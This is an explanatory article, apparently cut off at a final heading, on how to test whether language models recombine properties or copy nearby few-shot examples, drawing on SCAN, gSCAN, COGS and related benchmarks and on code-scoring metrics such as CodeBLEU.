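# Testing Whether In-Context Learners Recombine Properties or Copy Examples

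## In-context learning, copying and recombination

A language model learns in context when it uses the instructions and examples in its prompt to do a task, with no change to its weights, the internal numbers set during training. An example, also called a demonstration or few-shot example, is a solved case. For a model that writes code, it is usually an instruction together with the code that carries it out. Given a few examples and a new instruction, a capable model will often write the right code. It may work out each part of the answer separately and join the results, which is recombination, or it may copy all or part of the example that looks most like the new case. Researchers test which it does by giving it combinations that no example in the prompt shows.

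Take a board of 8×8 cells on which a program places coloured components. The task comes, with small changes, from Kranti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2024), in *Towards No-Code Programming of Cobots*, a study of code for a simulated assembly robot. The instruction is "Place a red washer in the 7th row, 4th column", and the correct code is one line:

`put(board, 'washer', 'red', 6, 3)`

The function `put` takes the board, the component type, the colour, the row and the column, in that order. Python counts from 0, so the 7th row becomes 6 and the 4th column becomes 3. Suppose the prompt contains these examples:

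| Instruction | Code |
|---|---|
| Place a yellow washer in the 7th row, 4th column | `put(board, 'washer', 'yellow', 6, 3)` |
| Place a red nut in the 2nd row, 5th column | `put(board, 'nut', 'red', 1, 4)` |
| Place a blue screw in the 3rd row, 8th column | `put(board, 'screw', 'blue', 2, 7)` |

The properties here are type, colour and location, and "washer", "red" and "7th row, 4th column" are property values. Every value in the new instruction occurs in the examples, but no example has a red washer, so red with washer is a held-out combination. The nearest example is the one that shares the most property values with the new instruction. Here it is the yellow washer, which has the right type and location.

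### Three routes to one line of code

The crudest approach a model could take is to repeat the yellow-washer line unchanged. The code would run and put a washer in the right cell, but in the wrong colour. Anyone who runs the code and looks at the board will notice the error.

A slightly more complex procedure also starts from the yellow-washer line but replaces one value. The instruction has "red" where the example has "yellow", so the model swaps that word and copies the rest of the line, including the 6 and the 3. The output is now correct, but the model could produce it without working out that the 7th row means 6, or even that the fourth argument has anything to do with rows.

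Full recombination handles each property separately. It puts the component word in the second slot, the colour word in the third, and the row and column numbers, each reduced by one, in the last two. The red nut and the blue screw are as useful for this as the yellow washer, since all three show the same rule. The output is identical, character for character, to that of the one-value edit.

We can distinguish the procedures by keeping the same examples and asking for a red screw in the 7th row, 4th column. Each example shares exactly one property value with this instruction, so changing a single value in any of them leaves another wrong.

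| Procedure | Asked for a red washer | Asked for a red screw |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the yellow-washer line | Yellow washer (wrong) | Yellow washer (wrong) |
| Repeat it with the colour changed | Red washer (right) | Red washer (wrong) |
| Work out each value separately | Red washer (right) | Red screw (right) |

These are idealised procedures, and the boundary between the last two is not sharp. A model that edits as many values as the instruction requires is very close to a recombiner. Location gives the best chance of telling them apart, because "red" and "screw" appear in the instruction and only need to be copied, whereas the row number has to be calculated. An instruction that names the 6th row requires a 5 in the code, and none of the example code contains a 5 to copy.

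### What an accuracy score leaves out

Suppose a test has 100 instructions, 95 of which differ from their nearest example in only one property. A model that always edits one value scores 95%. A model that recombines every time but miscounts the rows on five items also scores 95%. The score is a good measure of how often the robot will build the right thing, but it doesn't distinguish between these two models.

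Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *From Copying to Composition* that in ordinary evaluations of in-context learning, reusing a similar example and combining information from across the prompt lead to the same output. A correct answer is therefore evidence that the prompt helped, but not of how it helped.

Language models copy labels from the examples in their prompts, or at least older models did. *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) gave models product reviews to label as positive or negative. When the examples were chosen at random from the training data, it made little difference whether their labels were correct or random. Random labels hurt performance far more when the examples closely resembled the test review. *Z-ICL* then put the test review itself into the prompt as an example. With a correct label attached, GPT-J (a model with 6 billion weights) gave that label as its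 answer 90.8% of the time, and the larger GPT-NeoX did so 94.2% of the time. With a wrong label attached, they still gave that label 73.9% and 81.7% of the time, respectively.

That last experiment is a slightly unfair test. If the prompt states that the test sentence itself counts as "terrible", a model that gives that answer is arguably just following instructions. A vowel-counting task in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (2024) avoids this problem. The examples pair words with their number of vowels, and the test word is "Florida", so the right answer is 3. If a model answers 1 or 2 because those numbers appear in the examples, the paper calls this a copying error.

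### Compositionality and systematicity

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The term comes from the principle of compositionality, which holds that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how they fit together. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) traces the principle's history. Rudolf Carnap was the first to state it explicitly, while designing artificial languages for science, though philosophers often credit it to his teacher, Gottlob Frege. It became a hypothesis about people only after Noam Chomsky's work in the 1950s and 1960s. The hypothesis is that speakers understand sentences they have never heard because they assemble the meaning from parts they know.

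In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn turned this into an argument about neural networks. They observed that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", and they called this property systematicity. Someone who learned English by memorising a phrase book could lack it, because they could know one entry without knowing another. Since real speakers do have it, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thoughts must have parts that recur from one thought to the next, and that mental processes must operate on those parts. The neural networks of the day learned statistical associations, and nothing in their design guaranteed any such structure.

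On the grid, systematicity means that a learner that can handle "red washer" and "blue nut" should also be able to handle "red nut". A model that repeats the nearest line in its prompt is using the examples as fixed phrases rather than recombining their parts.

The 1988 argument is about what a design guarantees, so a network could still become systematic through training. Russin and colleagues review findings which suggest that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, partly teaches the model how to learn, and can enable it to generalise compositionally without any built-in rules. A given model still has to be tested for that ability.

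Russin and colleagues describe a toy language, due to the philosopher Gareth Evans, with ten names and ten predicates, which gives 100 possible sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and a rule for joining them. Another has memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. The two behave identically on those 100 sentences. To distinguish them, Evans proposed introducing a new name in a single sentence and then testing whether the speaker understands it with the other predicates. Only the speaker who knows the rule will. The same problem arises on the grid at a larger scale. Washers, nuts and screws in four colours on 64 cells make 768 possible single placements, and a learner that had stored all 768 would pass any test drawn only from that list.

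Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) point out in *Compositionality decomposed* that the principle of compositionality is formally empty on its own. A scheme that treats every whole sentence as a single part, with its own stored meaning, does not violate it. The principle is also about languages, so it doesn't settle what would make a model compositional. They therefore broke the idea into five tests. The first is whether a model systematically recombines known parts and rules. The others cover whether it can produce outputs longer than any in training, whether it composes meaning locally or globally, how it responds to synonyms, and whether it prefers rules to exceptions. Testing a model on a red washer that appears in none of the examples gives evidence about the first of these and almost none about the other four.

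### The SCAN experiments

The best-known test of systematicity in modern networks is SCAN, a miniature language that Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity*. Its 13 words form 20,910 commands, and each command translates into a sequence built from a set of six actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, on some commands and tested them on others.

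With the commands split at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, the best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. In another experiment, the training commands included "jump" on its own and "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination, but never "jump" combined with anything. The best network then got 1.2% of test commands such as "jump twice" right.

The gap has the same source as the ambiguity of the red washer. A random split leaves the pieces of nearly every test command in the training data. Lake and Baroni checked this for a network that trained on only 2% of the commands and still got about 54% right. Every command without "and" or "after" that appeared in its test set, either alone or as half of a joined command, also occurred in training, eight times on average.

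A third result is the most instructive for designing such tests. When the held-out command was "turn left" instead of "jump", the best network reached 90.3%. "Turn left" appeared only alone in training, but the action LTURN appeared very often in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had plenty of practice at combining it with other actions in its output. Even so, one network translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left", which would be surprising if it had learned a rule for "and".

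Other researchers disputed how much the failures showed. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) reports a rerun of the experiments in which well-tuned networks with attention (a mechanism for looking back at particular input words) generalised to some extent. Another objection is that a network trained on "jump" only in isolation gets little evidence that it is the same sort of word as "walk". *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) addresses this with tests that use only words the networks have already seen in combination, for instance by holding out "jump around right", and still finds failures where systematic rules are needed. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) describes the networks' successes as generalisation in a "fuzzy, similarity-based way". All of these networks were tiny by present standards, so their scores are no guide to what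 current models can do, but the experimental design is still used.

### Holding a combination out of training or out of the prompt

Lake and Baroni trained their SCAN networks from random weights, using only the commands in their training data. When they removed "jump twice" from that data, the network had never encountered it. We call this a training-level hold-out.

A test of in-context learning is usually much weaker, because it keeps the red washer out of the prompt but doesn't control what the model saw in training. That training almost certainly included the phrase "red washer" and a great deal of Python in which counting starts at 0. It may even have included the test items, a problem known as leakage. Training therefore gives the model a way to produce the right line that SCAN's networks never had. If the prompt describes the function `put`, the model can write the code from the description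 and the instruction, as any Python programmer would, without using the examples.

There is evidence that models often learn less from examples than they appear to. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that models could keep up to 95% of the benefit of examples when the prompt supplied only the inputs or only the set of possible labels, provided the format was right. Its proposed explanation is that the models had already learned how inputs relate to labels, such as the link between a favourable review and the word "positive", and needed the prompt mainly to show what kind of task to do. This probably applies only partly to the grid. A model may well know about rows and colours, but the order of the arguments in `put` is arbitrary, so the prompt has to supply it.

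At least three things can contribute to a model's answer: what it has stored in its weights, what it takes from the prompt based on how similar each example is to the new case, and blind copying of labels regardless of similarity. *Contrast Matters* (2026) measures these separately during fine-tuning. A prompt-level hold-out exposes blind copying fairly well but does little to separate the other two.

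The SCAN design is hard to run on a large pretrained model because it would require controlling which combinations occur in an enormous body of text. The 2022 survey *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* found no studies of compositional generalisation from pretraining to a later training stage, and described the question as philosophically and theoretically challenging in that setting.

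Researchers can partly avoid this problem by attaching familiar skills to unfamiliar signs. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used an asterisk before a pair of words to mean "replace each with its opposite" and a hash sign after the pair to mean "swap them". The right answer to "* Rich Humble #" is "Proud Poor". The models had learned in training that "poor" is the opposite of "rich", but they had to learn from the prompt what the signs meant. The prompts contained examples of each operation alone and, in most conditions, some examples of the two together. The 12 open models tested often carried out only one of the operations, as though the new case were another of the simpler examples.

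## Choosing test combinations that the examples never show

A prompt for testing recombination has to show every part of the answer without showing the parts together. Each item can be written as a triple of type, colour and location, such as (washer, red, A), where A is a region of the board. The examples in the prompt are triples with their code, and the test item is another triple. Each example shares between 0 and 3 properties with the test item.

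An evaluator can then place three conditions on the examples:

- Coverage: each value in the test item appears in at least one example.
- New triple: no example agrees with the test item on all three properties.
- No shared pair: no example agrees with the test item on two or more properties.

A prompt with no shared pair also always has a new triple, so the practical choice is between a weak test, which requires coverage and a new triple, and a strict test, which requires coverage and no shared pair.

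If the examples don't cover every value in a test item, the item tests a new value rather than a new combination. Suppose none of the examples includes a red object. A model that gets the red washer wrong may be able to combine values but not know whether `put` expects `'red'`, `'r'` or a number. A correct answer is also hard to interpret, because a pretrained model can take the word from the instruction without using the examples.

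If the test item's triple of values already appears in an example, the prompt contains the answer, and a model can be correct by copying it verbatim. If an example shares two of the three values with the test item, the model can still be correct by copying that example's answer and changing one value, as it could for the red washer.

*Beyond Prediction* (2026) still uses the weak test. It gives a model 100 or 200 examples of a hidden yes-or-no rule and then asks about 32 new cases whose combinations of attributes don't occur in the examples. The model therefore can't copy the answer from an identical example, but it could still copy from a similar one, because with so many examples, many of the new cases probably differ from one of them in a single attribute.

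### Why random prompts rarely pass the strict test

Take four component types, four colours and four regions, which make 64 triples. They agree with (washer, red, A) to different degrees:

| Properties in agreement with (washer, red, A) | Number of triples |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27 |
| 1 | 27 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 (the test item itself) | 1 |

Now draw five different examples at random from all 64. The test triple is absent from 59/64 of such prompts, or about 92%, so an evaluator who checks only for a new triple will nearly always be satisfied. To have no shared pair, all five examples must come from the 54 triples that agree on at most one property:

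(54 × 53 × 52 × 51 × 50) / (64 × 63 × 62 × 61 × 60) ≈ 0.41

Most of these prompts fail on coverage. Of the 54 triples, nine share only the type with the test item, nine only the colour and nine only the region, and a strict prompt needs at least one from each group of nine. Write C(n, 5) for the number of ways to choose five things from n. Subtracting the prompts that lack a value, and correcting for those that lack more than one, gives

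C(54, 5) − 3 × C(45, 5) + 3 × C(36, 5) − C(27, 5) = 547,479

strict prompts out of C(64, 5) = 7,624,512, which is about 7%.

| What five random examples satisfy | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| New triple | 92% |
| New triple and coverage (weak test) | 39% |
| No shared pair | 41% |
| No shared pair and coverage (strict test) | 7% |

About four-fifths of the random prompts that pass the weak test contain an example that differs from the test item in just one value. A model that only copies an example and changes one value would do very well on them.

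Longer prompts aren't much more likely to be strict, because each extra example raises the chance that all three values appear but also the chance that two of them appear together. The chance of a strict prompt peaks at about 11% with eight examples and then falls. Evaluators who want strict prompts therefore have to construct them or discard roughly nine out of ten random ones.

Construction is easy. Each value needs an example of its own, so three examples is the minimum. For the test item (washer, red, A), these will do:

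| Example | Value it shares with the test item |
|---|---|
| (washer, blue, B) | washer |
| (nut, red, C) | red |
| (screw, green, A) | A |

As with the red screw, a one-value edit of any of these lines fails.

Three examples are enough here only because the code uses the same words as the instruction. With invented symbols, the code for (washer, blue, B) might contain 'dax', 'wif' and 'zup'. Because each value of the test item occurs only once in the prompt, nothing would show whether 'dax' meant washer, blue or B, and several answers would fit the examples equally well. Adding the example (washer, green, D) removes the ambiguity. Its code shares 'dax' with the other washer's code and one symbol with the green screw's, which identifies the slots for type and colour and leaves the remaining slot for the region. The new example shares only "washer" with the test item, so the prompt is still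 strict.

None of these conditions guarantees that the required code computes a new function, because two different combinations can compute the same one. For example, reversing a list and then sorting it gives the same result as just sorting it.

### Yellow squares and red squares

Most experience with held-out combinations comes from withholding them from the training data. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) adapted SCAN to a grid. In the resulting task, gSCAN, a network receives a command such as "walk to the small red circle" and the positions of all the objects, and must produce the moves that carry out the command.

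The training set held out two colour-shape pairs in different ways. A yellow square was the target in 16,725 training items, but the command always referred to it without its colour, as "the square", "the small square" or "the big square". Red squares appeared in the background but were never the target.

The network produced the right moves 97.7% of the time on a random split, but only 55.0% of the time for yellow squares and 23.5% for red squares. The red-square failure is clearer, because the yellow-square score had a standard deviation of 39 points across three training runs and its average doesn't mean much.

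Other held-out pairs gave very different results. The network had trained on "pull" in 68,700 items and "while spinning" in 66,229, but never on both together. It got 22.7% of the combined commands right. It scored 92.5% on pushing squares of one size that it had only pulled in training. The training data also showed that circles and cylinders of that size needed two pushes per cell, so several kinds of training example supported the right answer.

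The most extreme result was a score of 0% on targets to the south-west of the agent, even though the network had walked in every other direction during training, including due south and due west. It usually went all the way west or all the way south and then failed to turn. Ruis and colleagues suggest that it couldn't generate the required pattern of turns spread over the sequence. An evaluator who holds out a combination in the instructions can therefore end up testing an unfamiliar output pattern too.

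Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *ReaSCAN*, found a flaw in the yellow-square test. If the only square on the grid is yellow, a network can ignore the word "yellow" and still walk to the right object, so it can pass without using the new combination. Only 62.7% of the test items required both words. Colour alone was enough in 25.2%, and shape alone in 10.6%.

Their own benchmark, ReaSCAN, adds distractors to prevent this. A command about a yellow square comes with squares of other colours and yellow objects of other shapes. The choice of distractors affects scores even when no combinations are held out. On commands with two relative clauses, one network scored 52.8% with carefully chosen distractors and 89.8% with random ones. Code for the robot's board avoids this problem under any rule for selecting combinations, including the one Kranti and colleagues use. The code must state the type,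 colour and location, and a mistake in any of them changes what the robot builds.

The low scores on these benchmarks are now history. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, found that a general-purpose transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, did well on most of the gSCAN splits. Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, then built a transformer that did well on most of ReaSCAN:

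| Held out of ReaSCAN's training data | Recurrent network (2021) | Graph network (2021) | Transformer (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase "yellow square" | 50.4% | 92.3% | 99.6% |
| Red squares as targets | 14.7% | 42.1% | 93.1% |
| The phrase "small cylinder" | 51.0% | 87.5% | 98.9% |
| Certain objects in the same command | 52.2% | 69.7% | 93.9% |
| Two relations in the same command | 39.4% | 52.8% | 86.0% |

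Sikarwar and colleagues also made a simpler task, in which the model only has to find the object that a phrase describes. A transformer with a single layer and a single attention head could do this for new combinations of attributes, so a very simple model can pass this kind of test.

They also showed that another of ReaSCAN's tests was unfair. The training commands joined two clauses with "and", as in "in the same row as the blue cylinder and in the same column as a green circle". The test commands replaced "and" with "that is", so the last clause described the cylinder and not the target. Nothing in the training data showed that the two wordings should be read differently. The transformer scored 27.3%, and 93% of the time it gave the same answer as it did when the command said "and". That was a reasonable guess given its training data. The three-example prompt with invented symbols has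 the same defect, because its examples don't determine the answer.

### Held-out roles and operations

A test can also hold out combinations of words and grammatical roles, rather than properties such as colour and shape. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) does this with a network that translates English sentences into logical formulas. In training, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject ("A hedgehog ate the cake"), and in the test it appears as an object ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). COGS has 21 such cases, including verbs that move from active to passive and clauses that nest more deeply than any in training.

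For each case that needed one, Kim and Linzen added a single training sentence showing the word in its original role, reasoning that people need only a few exposures to a word before they can use it elsewhere. The networks scored 96–99% on ordinary test sentences and 16–35% on the held-out cases. New combinations of sentence structures were harder for them than familiar words in new positions. One exposure among 24,155 training items is very little for a network that starts from random weights, so some of these failures may come from learning the word poorly rather than failing to recombine it.

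Test designers also have to decide whether to show the parts on their own. *COGITAO* (2025), a framework for visual puzzles on grids, covers both options. In one setting, the training data contains single transformations and some pairs of them. In another, it contains only pairs. Both settings test unseen pairs of the same transformations. The first setting has no direct counterpart on the robot's board, because every component has a colour and a location.

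For programs, the natural parts are operations. Shi, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Generalization and Decomposition in Neural Program Synthesis*, divided the operations of a small language into groups. With two groups, A and B, the main splits look like this:

| Test | Programs in training | Programs in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Mix the groups | A with A, B with B | A with B |
| Reverse the order | A, then B | B, then A |
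| Use a new operation | The operation alone, and programs without it | Programs that contain it |

A test can combine properties from groups that the examples keep separate. This is like training a model on scripts that use either TensorFlow or NumPy, two Python libraries, and then asking it for a script that uses both. The examples cover every individual property but never show a pairing across the groups.

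A standard transformer that learned to write text-editing programs solved 51.3% of the problems that mixed groups, but only 4.7% of those that reversed the order. Shi and colleagues think the fixed order was such an obvious pattern that the network learned it as a rule. This is a real difficulty for the method, because every training program put A first, so the data did support the rule. To address it, they trained the networks for 30 more steps on a small batch of 20 ordinary programs and 20 from the test distribution. The best score on the reversed order rose from 6.6% to 53.6%, so the networks could apparently write such programs once they had evidence that the order could change.

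*ExeDec* (Shi, Hong and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by the same group, used these splits to test prompted models. It gave Google's PaLM 2 a description of an invented Python library, four solved examples from the training side of a split and one problem from the test side. Each problem consisted of sample inputs and outputs, and the model had to write the program. For programs that manipulate lists, with one attempt per problem, PaLM 2 solved 23 of 200 problems when the examples and the problem came from the same distribution, 1 of 200 when the problem mixed groups and 6 of 200 when it reversed the order.

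Those numbers are weak evidence about present-day models, and even in 2023 they left little room for a comparison because the model failed almost 90% of the ordinary problems. The prompts also leave to chance whether the examples show every operation a problem needs. Four programs of at most three steps contain at most 12 operations, so a problem can easily need one that appears only in the description of the library. A failure on such a problem could come from an unfamiliar operation or from an unfamiliar combination.

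### Orthotopic evaluation

These studies held out different amounts, which makes their scores hard to compare. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single procedure with adjustable difficulty, called orthotopic evaluation after the orthotope, a box in any number of dimensions. The paper applies it to networks that name the properties of a picture, such as shape, size and colour, but the procedure works on any set of labelled combinations.

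The evaluator first sets aside some values of each property. On the small board, let these be "washer", "red" and "A", one for each property. The evaluator then chooses a number c, which the paper calls the compositional similarity index, and moves every item with set-aside values for at least c + 1 properties from the training data to the test set.

With c = 2, the only group contains all three properties, so the procedure removes only (washer, red, A). With c = 1, the groups are the three pairs, so it removes every triple with at least two set-aside values. With c = 0, it removes every triple with at least one set-aside value.

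| c | Triples for testing | Triples for training | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None held out | 64 | Nothing: ordinary test |
| 2 | 1 | 63 | The triple |
| 1 | 10 | 54 | At least one pair |
| 0 | 37 | 27 | At least one value |

The 54 training triples for c = 1 are the same 54 that can appear in a strict prompt for (washer, red, A). Of the ten test items, only (washer, red, A) is strict, because it shares no pair with any training triple. Each of the other nine contains one new pair and two familiar ones. For example, (washer, red, B) matches the training triple (washer, blue, B) on two properties, so changing one value would give the right answer. An average score at c = 1 therefore mixes strict items with easier ones, and an evaluator who wants to rule out simple edits should report the strict items separately.

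Tests vary c because a network can succeed without separating all the properties. Suppose it has learned "small cube" as a unit and colour separately. With c = 2, it can recognise a small blue cube because training included small cubes in other colours. If training had included no small cubes, the network would not have learned that unit and would fail. Camposampiero and colleagues point out that some earlier studies tested the harder case and others the easier one, but used the same name for both.

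The procedure also needs only one training run per network at a given c, because a single split covers all the properties. The older method holds out one pair of properties at a time and trains a new network for each pair, which takes 3 runs for three properties and 15 for six. However, the single split removes about 40% of the data, while the pairwise method removes only 10%. Accuracy was 11.6% lower on average under the new procedure, probably in part because the training set was smaller.

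Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 networks on six image datasets. They adjusted the number of set-aside values to leave about 60% of the data for training at every value of c, so differences between levels don't come from the amount of data. No network generalised at c = 0, and almost all were perfect when the test contained only familiar combinations. Between these extremes, accuracy mostly rose with c. On two of the datasets, most networks scored close to 100% when c was at least 2 but struggled at c = 1, so a researcher who tested only the easier levels would have missed the failure.

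Network design also mattered. Giving each property its own separate network raised accuracy by about 21% on average over the best standard design, but made the model several times larger. A smaller version separates only the first layer by property and shares the rest. On a dataset of simple shapes, a standard network reached 11.3% accuracy, the smaller version 66.2% and the fully separate version 76.1%. Pretrained networks generally did worse than networks trained from scratch, but because these were image classifiers, that result is only weak evidence about language models.

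The choice of which values to set aside also affects the difficulty. The experiments always took them from one end of each property's range. This makes no difference for shapes, because they have no natural order. For sizes and positions, a network may be able to fill a gap in the middle of the range but not go beyond the end. Similarly, on the robot's board, holding out combinations with row 8 could be harder than holding out combinations with row 4.

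### Variety in the training combinations

How well a network handles a held-out pair also depends on how many other pairs it has seen. In *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*, Berlot-Attwell, Carrell and colleagues (2023) studied visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. They made 29 training sets of 560,000 question-picture pairs. Each set left out one pair of attribute values, such as "rubber cylinder", from both the pictures and the questions. An earlier test on the same kind of pictures had removed combinations only from the pictures, so the held-out phrase could still appear in training questions.

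Berlot-Attwell and colleagues call the difference between accuracy on familiar pairs and accuracy on held-out pairs the systematicity gap. With more training data, overall performance improved but the gap didn't close. For their main model, a transformer called LXMERT, it levelled off at 5–6 points on complex questions. The gap did depend on the number of possible combinations of the two attributes. For attributes with 6 combinations, such as material and shape (2 × 3), it settled at 7–14 points. For those with 16 or more, such as size and colour (2 × 8), it was usually close to zero, even though each combination had fewer examples. The researchers think that seeing many combinations teaches a model how two attributes interact, whereas a model that has seen only a few doesn't need to learn any rule for combining them.

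The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the evidence. They didn't change the number of values per attribute, so the most varied pairs always involved colour, which may be easier to combine with other attributes. However, size and material have two values each, and the gap still varied with the number of combinations when the researchers compared those attributes with the others.

A held-out test can be too easy when objects have many attributes. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) reserves 20% of all possible objects for testing and trains models on 80%, 40% or 20% of them. On one dataset, Super-CLEVR, even models trained on the smallest of these sets did as well on new objects as on familiar ones, so the paper replaced the three sets with ones containing 10%, 5% and 1% of the objects. Its explanation is that Super-CLEVR's objects have many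 attributes, not all of which matter for answering the questions.

How far this carries over to prompts is unclear. Four types and four colours make 16 combinations, the level at which the gap for LXMERT nearly vanished, but a prompt with five examples can show at most five of them. A language model's training data also contains far more combinations of colour and object than any prompt could show.

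## Scoring generated code for copying and recombination

Kranti and colleagues score code for the robot's board by exact match, CodeBLEU and execution success. The table gives each of these scores for four possible answers to "Place a red washer in the 7th row, 4th column". As before, the prompt's examples are a yellow washer in that cell, a red nut and a blue screw.

| Output | Exact match | CodeBLEU | Execution success |
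|---|---|---|---|
| `put(board, 'washer', 'red', 6, 3)` | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| `put(board, "washer", "red", 6, 3)` | 0 | 0.79 | 1 |
| `put(board, 'washer', 'yellow', 6, 3)` | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| `put(board, 'washer', 'green', 6, 3)` | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |

Python treats single and double quotes identically, so the two red washers are equally correct. The yellow washer copies the nearest example in full. Green is a valid colour on the board, but no example uses it.

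Exact match compares the output with a reference solution and counts any difference as a failure, so it rejects the line with double quotes. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) call this scoring "too strict" in *CodeBLEU*. The problem gets worse with longer programs because there are more ways to write them. On one of Kranti and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4 built every structure correctly but scored zero on exact match.

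Execution success is the share of items for which running the code builds exactly the target structure. The evaluator runs each program and compares the type, colour and location of every component with the target. This scores all four lines correctly. Ren and colleagues object that running code requires a separate set-up for each programming language. That is a fair point in general but matters little for a board with its own simulator. The measure is also all-or-nothing, so a program that gets one colour wrong scores 0, the same as a program that crashes.

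### How CodeBLEU works

Ren and colleagues designed CodeBLEU to give partial credit to code that resembles the reference. It is a weighted sum of four scores:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × BLEU_weighted + γ × Match_tree + δ × Match_flow

BLEU comes from machine translation. It splits the output into tokens (here words, numbers and punctuation marks) and calculates p₁, the share of its tokens that also occur in the reference. It does the same for runs of two, three and four tokens, and combines the results:

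BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. It equals 1 when the lengths are the same, as they are here.

The weighted version compares only single tokens and gives keywords such as `for` and `return` five times the weight of other tokens. Match_tree compares the grammatical structure of the two programs after removing the names and values. Match_flow compares how values pass from one variable to another. Ren and colleagues start with a weight of 0.25 for each part, but recommend 0.4 each for Match_tree and Match_flow and 0.1 each for the other two.

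A single call to `put` has no data flow between variables. In such cases, Microsoft's code for the data-flow part of the score returns 0 and warns that users should consider ignoring it. The scores in the table therefore omit this part and weight the other three equally.

The reference line has 12 tokens if each quoted word counts as one. Changing `'red'` to `'yellow'` preserves 11 of the 12 tokens, 9 of the 11 pairs, 7 of the 10 runs of three and 5 of the 9 runs of four:

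BLEU = (11/12 × 9/11 × 7/10 × 5/9)^(1/4) ≈ 0.73

The line contains no keywords, so BLEU_weighted is 11/12, or 0.92. Match_tree is 1 because the structure is the same. The average is 0.88. The calculation for green is identical.

The double quotes change two tokens, `'washer'` and `'red'`, so the line scores only 0.79. CodeBLEU ranks a copied line that builds the wrong thing above a line that builds the right one. The recommended weights keep the same order, giving 0.94 to the line with the wrong colours and 0.90 to the line with double quotes.

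The scores depend on how the software splits the code into tokens. If it splits only at spaces, the line has five tokens and the colour is the middle one, so a wrong colour leaves no three consecutive tokens intact. BLEU is then 0 unless the software smooths the score, as the documentation for NLTK, a Python language-processing library, explains. Without smoothing, CodeBLEU falls to 0.60 for the wrong colours and 0.53 for the double quotes, so the wrong colours still score higher.

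Wrong locations lower the score as little as wrong colours do. A 12-token line scores 0.88 with a wrong row and 0.91 with a wrong column. The column error scores slightly higher only because the column comes near the end of the line, where fewer runs of tokens include it. In a program with five such lines, one wrong colour lowers the score to just 0.98. Match_flow wouldn't detect the mistake in a longer program either, because it compares how values pass between variables, not what the values are. Kranti and colleagues reach the same conclusion about wrong property values and warn against relying on CodeBLEU alone for this kind of task.

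The evidence for CodeBLEU as a general measure of quality is also fairly thin. Ren and colleagues report correlations of 0.97–0.98 with programmers' ratings, against 0.92–0.97 for BLEU, but each correlation was calculated from only three or four systems. Evtikhiev and Sokolov (2022), in *Out of the BLEU*, asked developers to grade mostly one-line Python solutions and compared the grades with six automatic metrics, including CodeBLEU. When two models' scores differed by less than 5 points out of 100, none of the metrics reliably predicted which model people would prefer. A model that got one colour wrong in every five-line program would lose only about 2 points. Researchers still build on CodeBLEU, for example in *CFCEval* (2025), which evaluates the security of generated code.

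Execution success is the best of the three for the robot's board. However, it gives both the yellow washer and the green washer a 0, and a test for copying needs to distinguish them.

### Tracing wrong values to the examples

To find out whether a model is copying, an evaluator can record whether each wrong value matches the nearest example, another example or none of them. A wrong yellow matches the nearest example, a wrong blue matches the screw, and a wrong green matches nothing in the prompt. It is best to read the values off the finished board, so that differences in coding style don't matter, and to count separately any programs that don't run. Kranti and colleagues' error categories record which property was wrong, but not where the wrong value came from.

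Some wrong colours will match the nearest example's by chance. With four colours, one of them correct, a wrong colour picked at random has a one in three chance of matching. In an invented case with 30 wrong-colour answers, each item has one wrong colour that belongs to the nearest example, one that belongs to another example and one that belongs to no example.

| The wrong colour matches | Expected by chance | Observed (invented) |
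|---|---|---|
| The nearest example | 10 | 24 |
| Another example | 10 | 4 |
| No example | 10 | 2 |

If the errors were random picks from the wrong colours, the probability of 24 or more matching the nearest example would be about one in five million, so they are clearly not random.

Matches between wrong answers and the nearest example could still have another cause. If the model answers "yellow" whenever it fails to work out the colour, and the nearest example is yellow in 24 of the 30 items, it can produce 24 matches without copying. The evaluator can prevent this by having each wrong colour appear equally often in the nearest example. The evaluator can also compare each wrong answer with the nearest example from a different, randomly chosen item. If the model is just defaulting to yellow, these shuffled pairs will match about as often as the real ones.

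Locations are more informative than colours because there are many more of them. With 64 cells, a random wrong location has a 1 in 63 chance of matching a given example. But wrong locations are rarely random. A model that counts from 1 instead of Python's 0 will place the washer one row too low and one column too far right. If an example occupies that cell, the counting mistake will look like copying, so no example should occupy a cell next to the target.

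In a strict prompt, where no example shares two values with the test item, several examples may be equally near. The evaluator should then record which example each wrong value matches. Suppose the instruction asks for a red washer in region A and the model puts a blue washer in region B, as one of the examples does. If the model had picked each wrong value at random from three options, both would match that example only one time in nine. This pair of errors is therefore stronger evidence of copying than a single wrong colour would be.

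### The 2024 study of copying neurons

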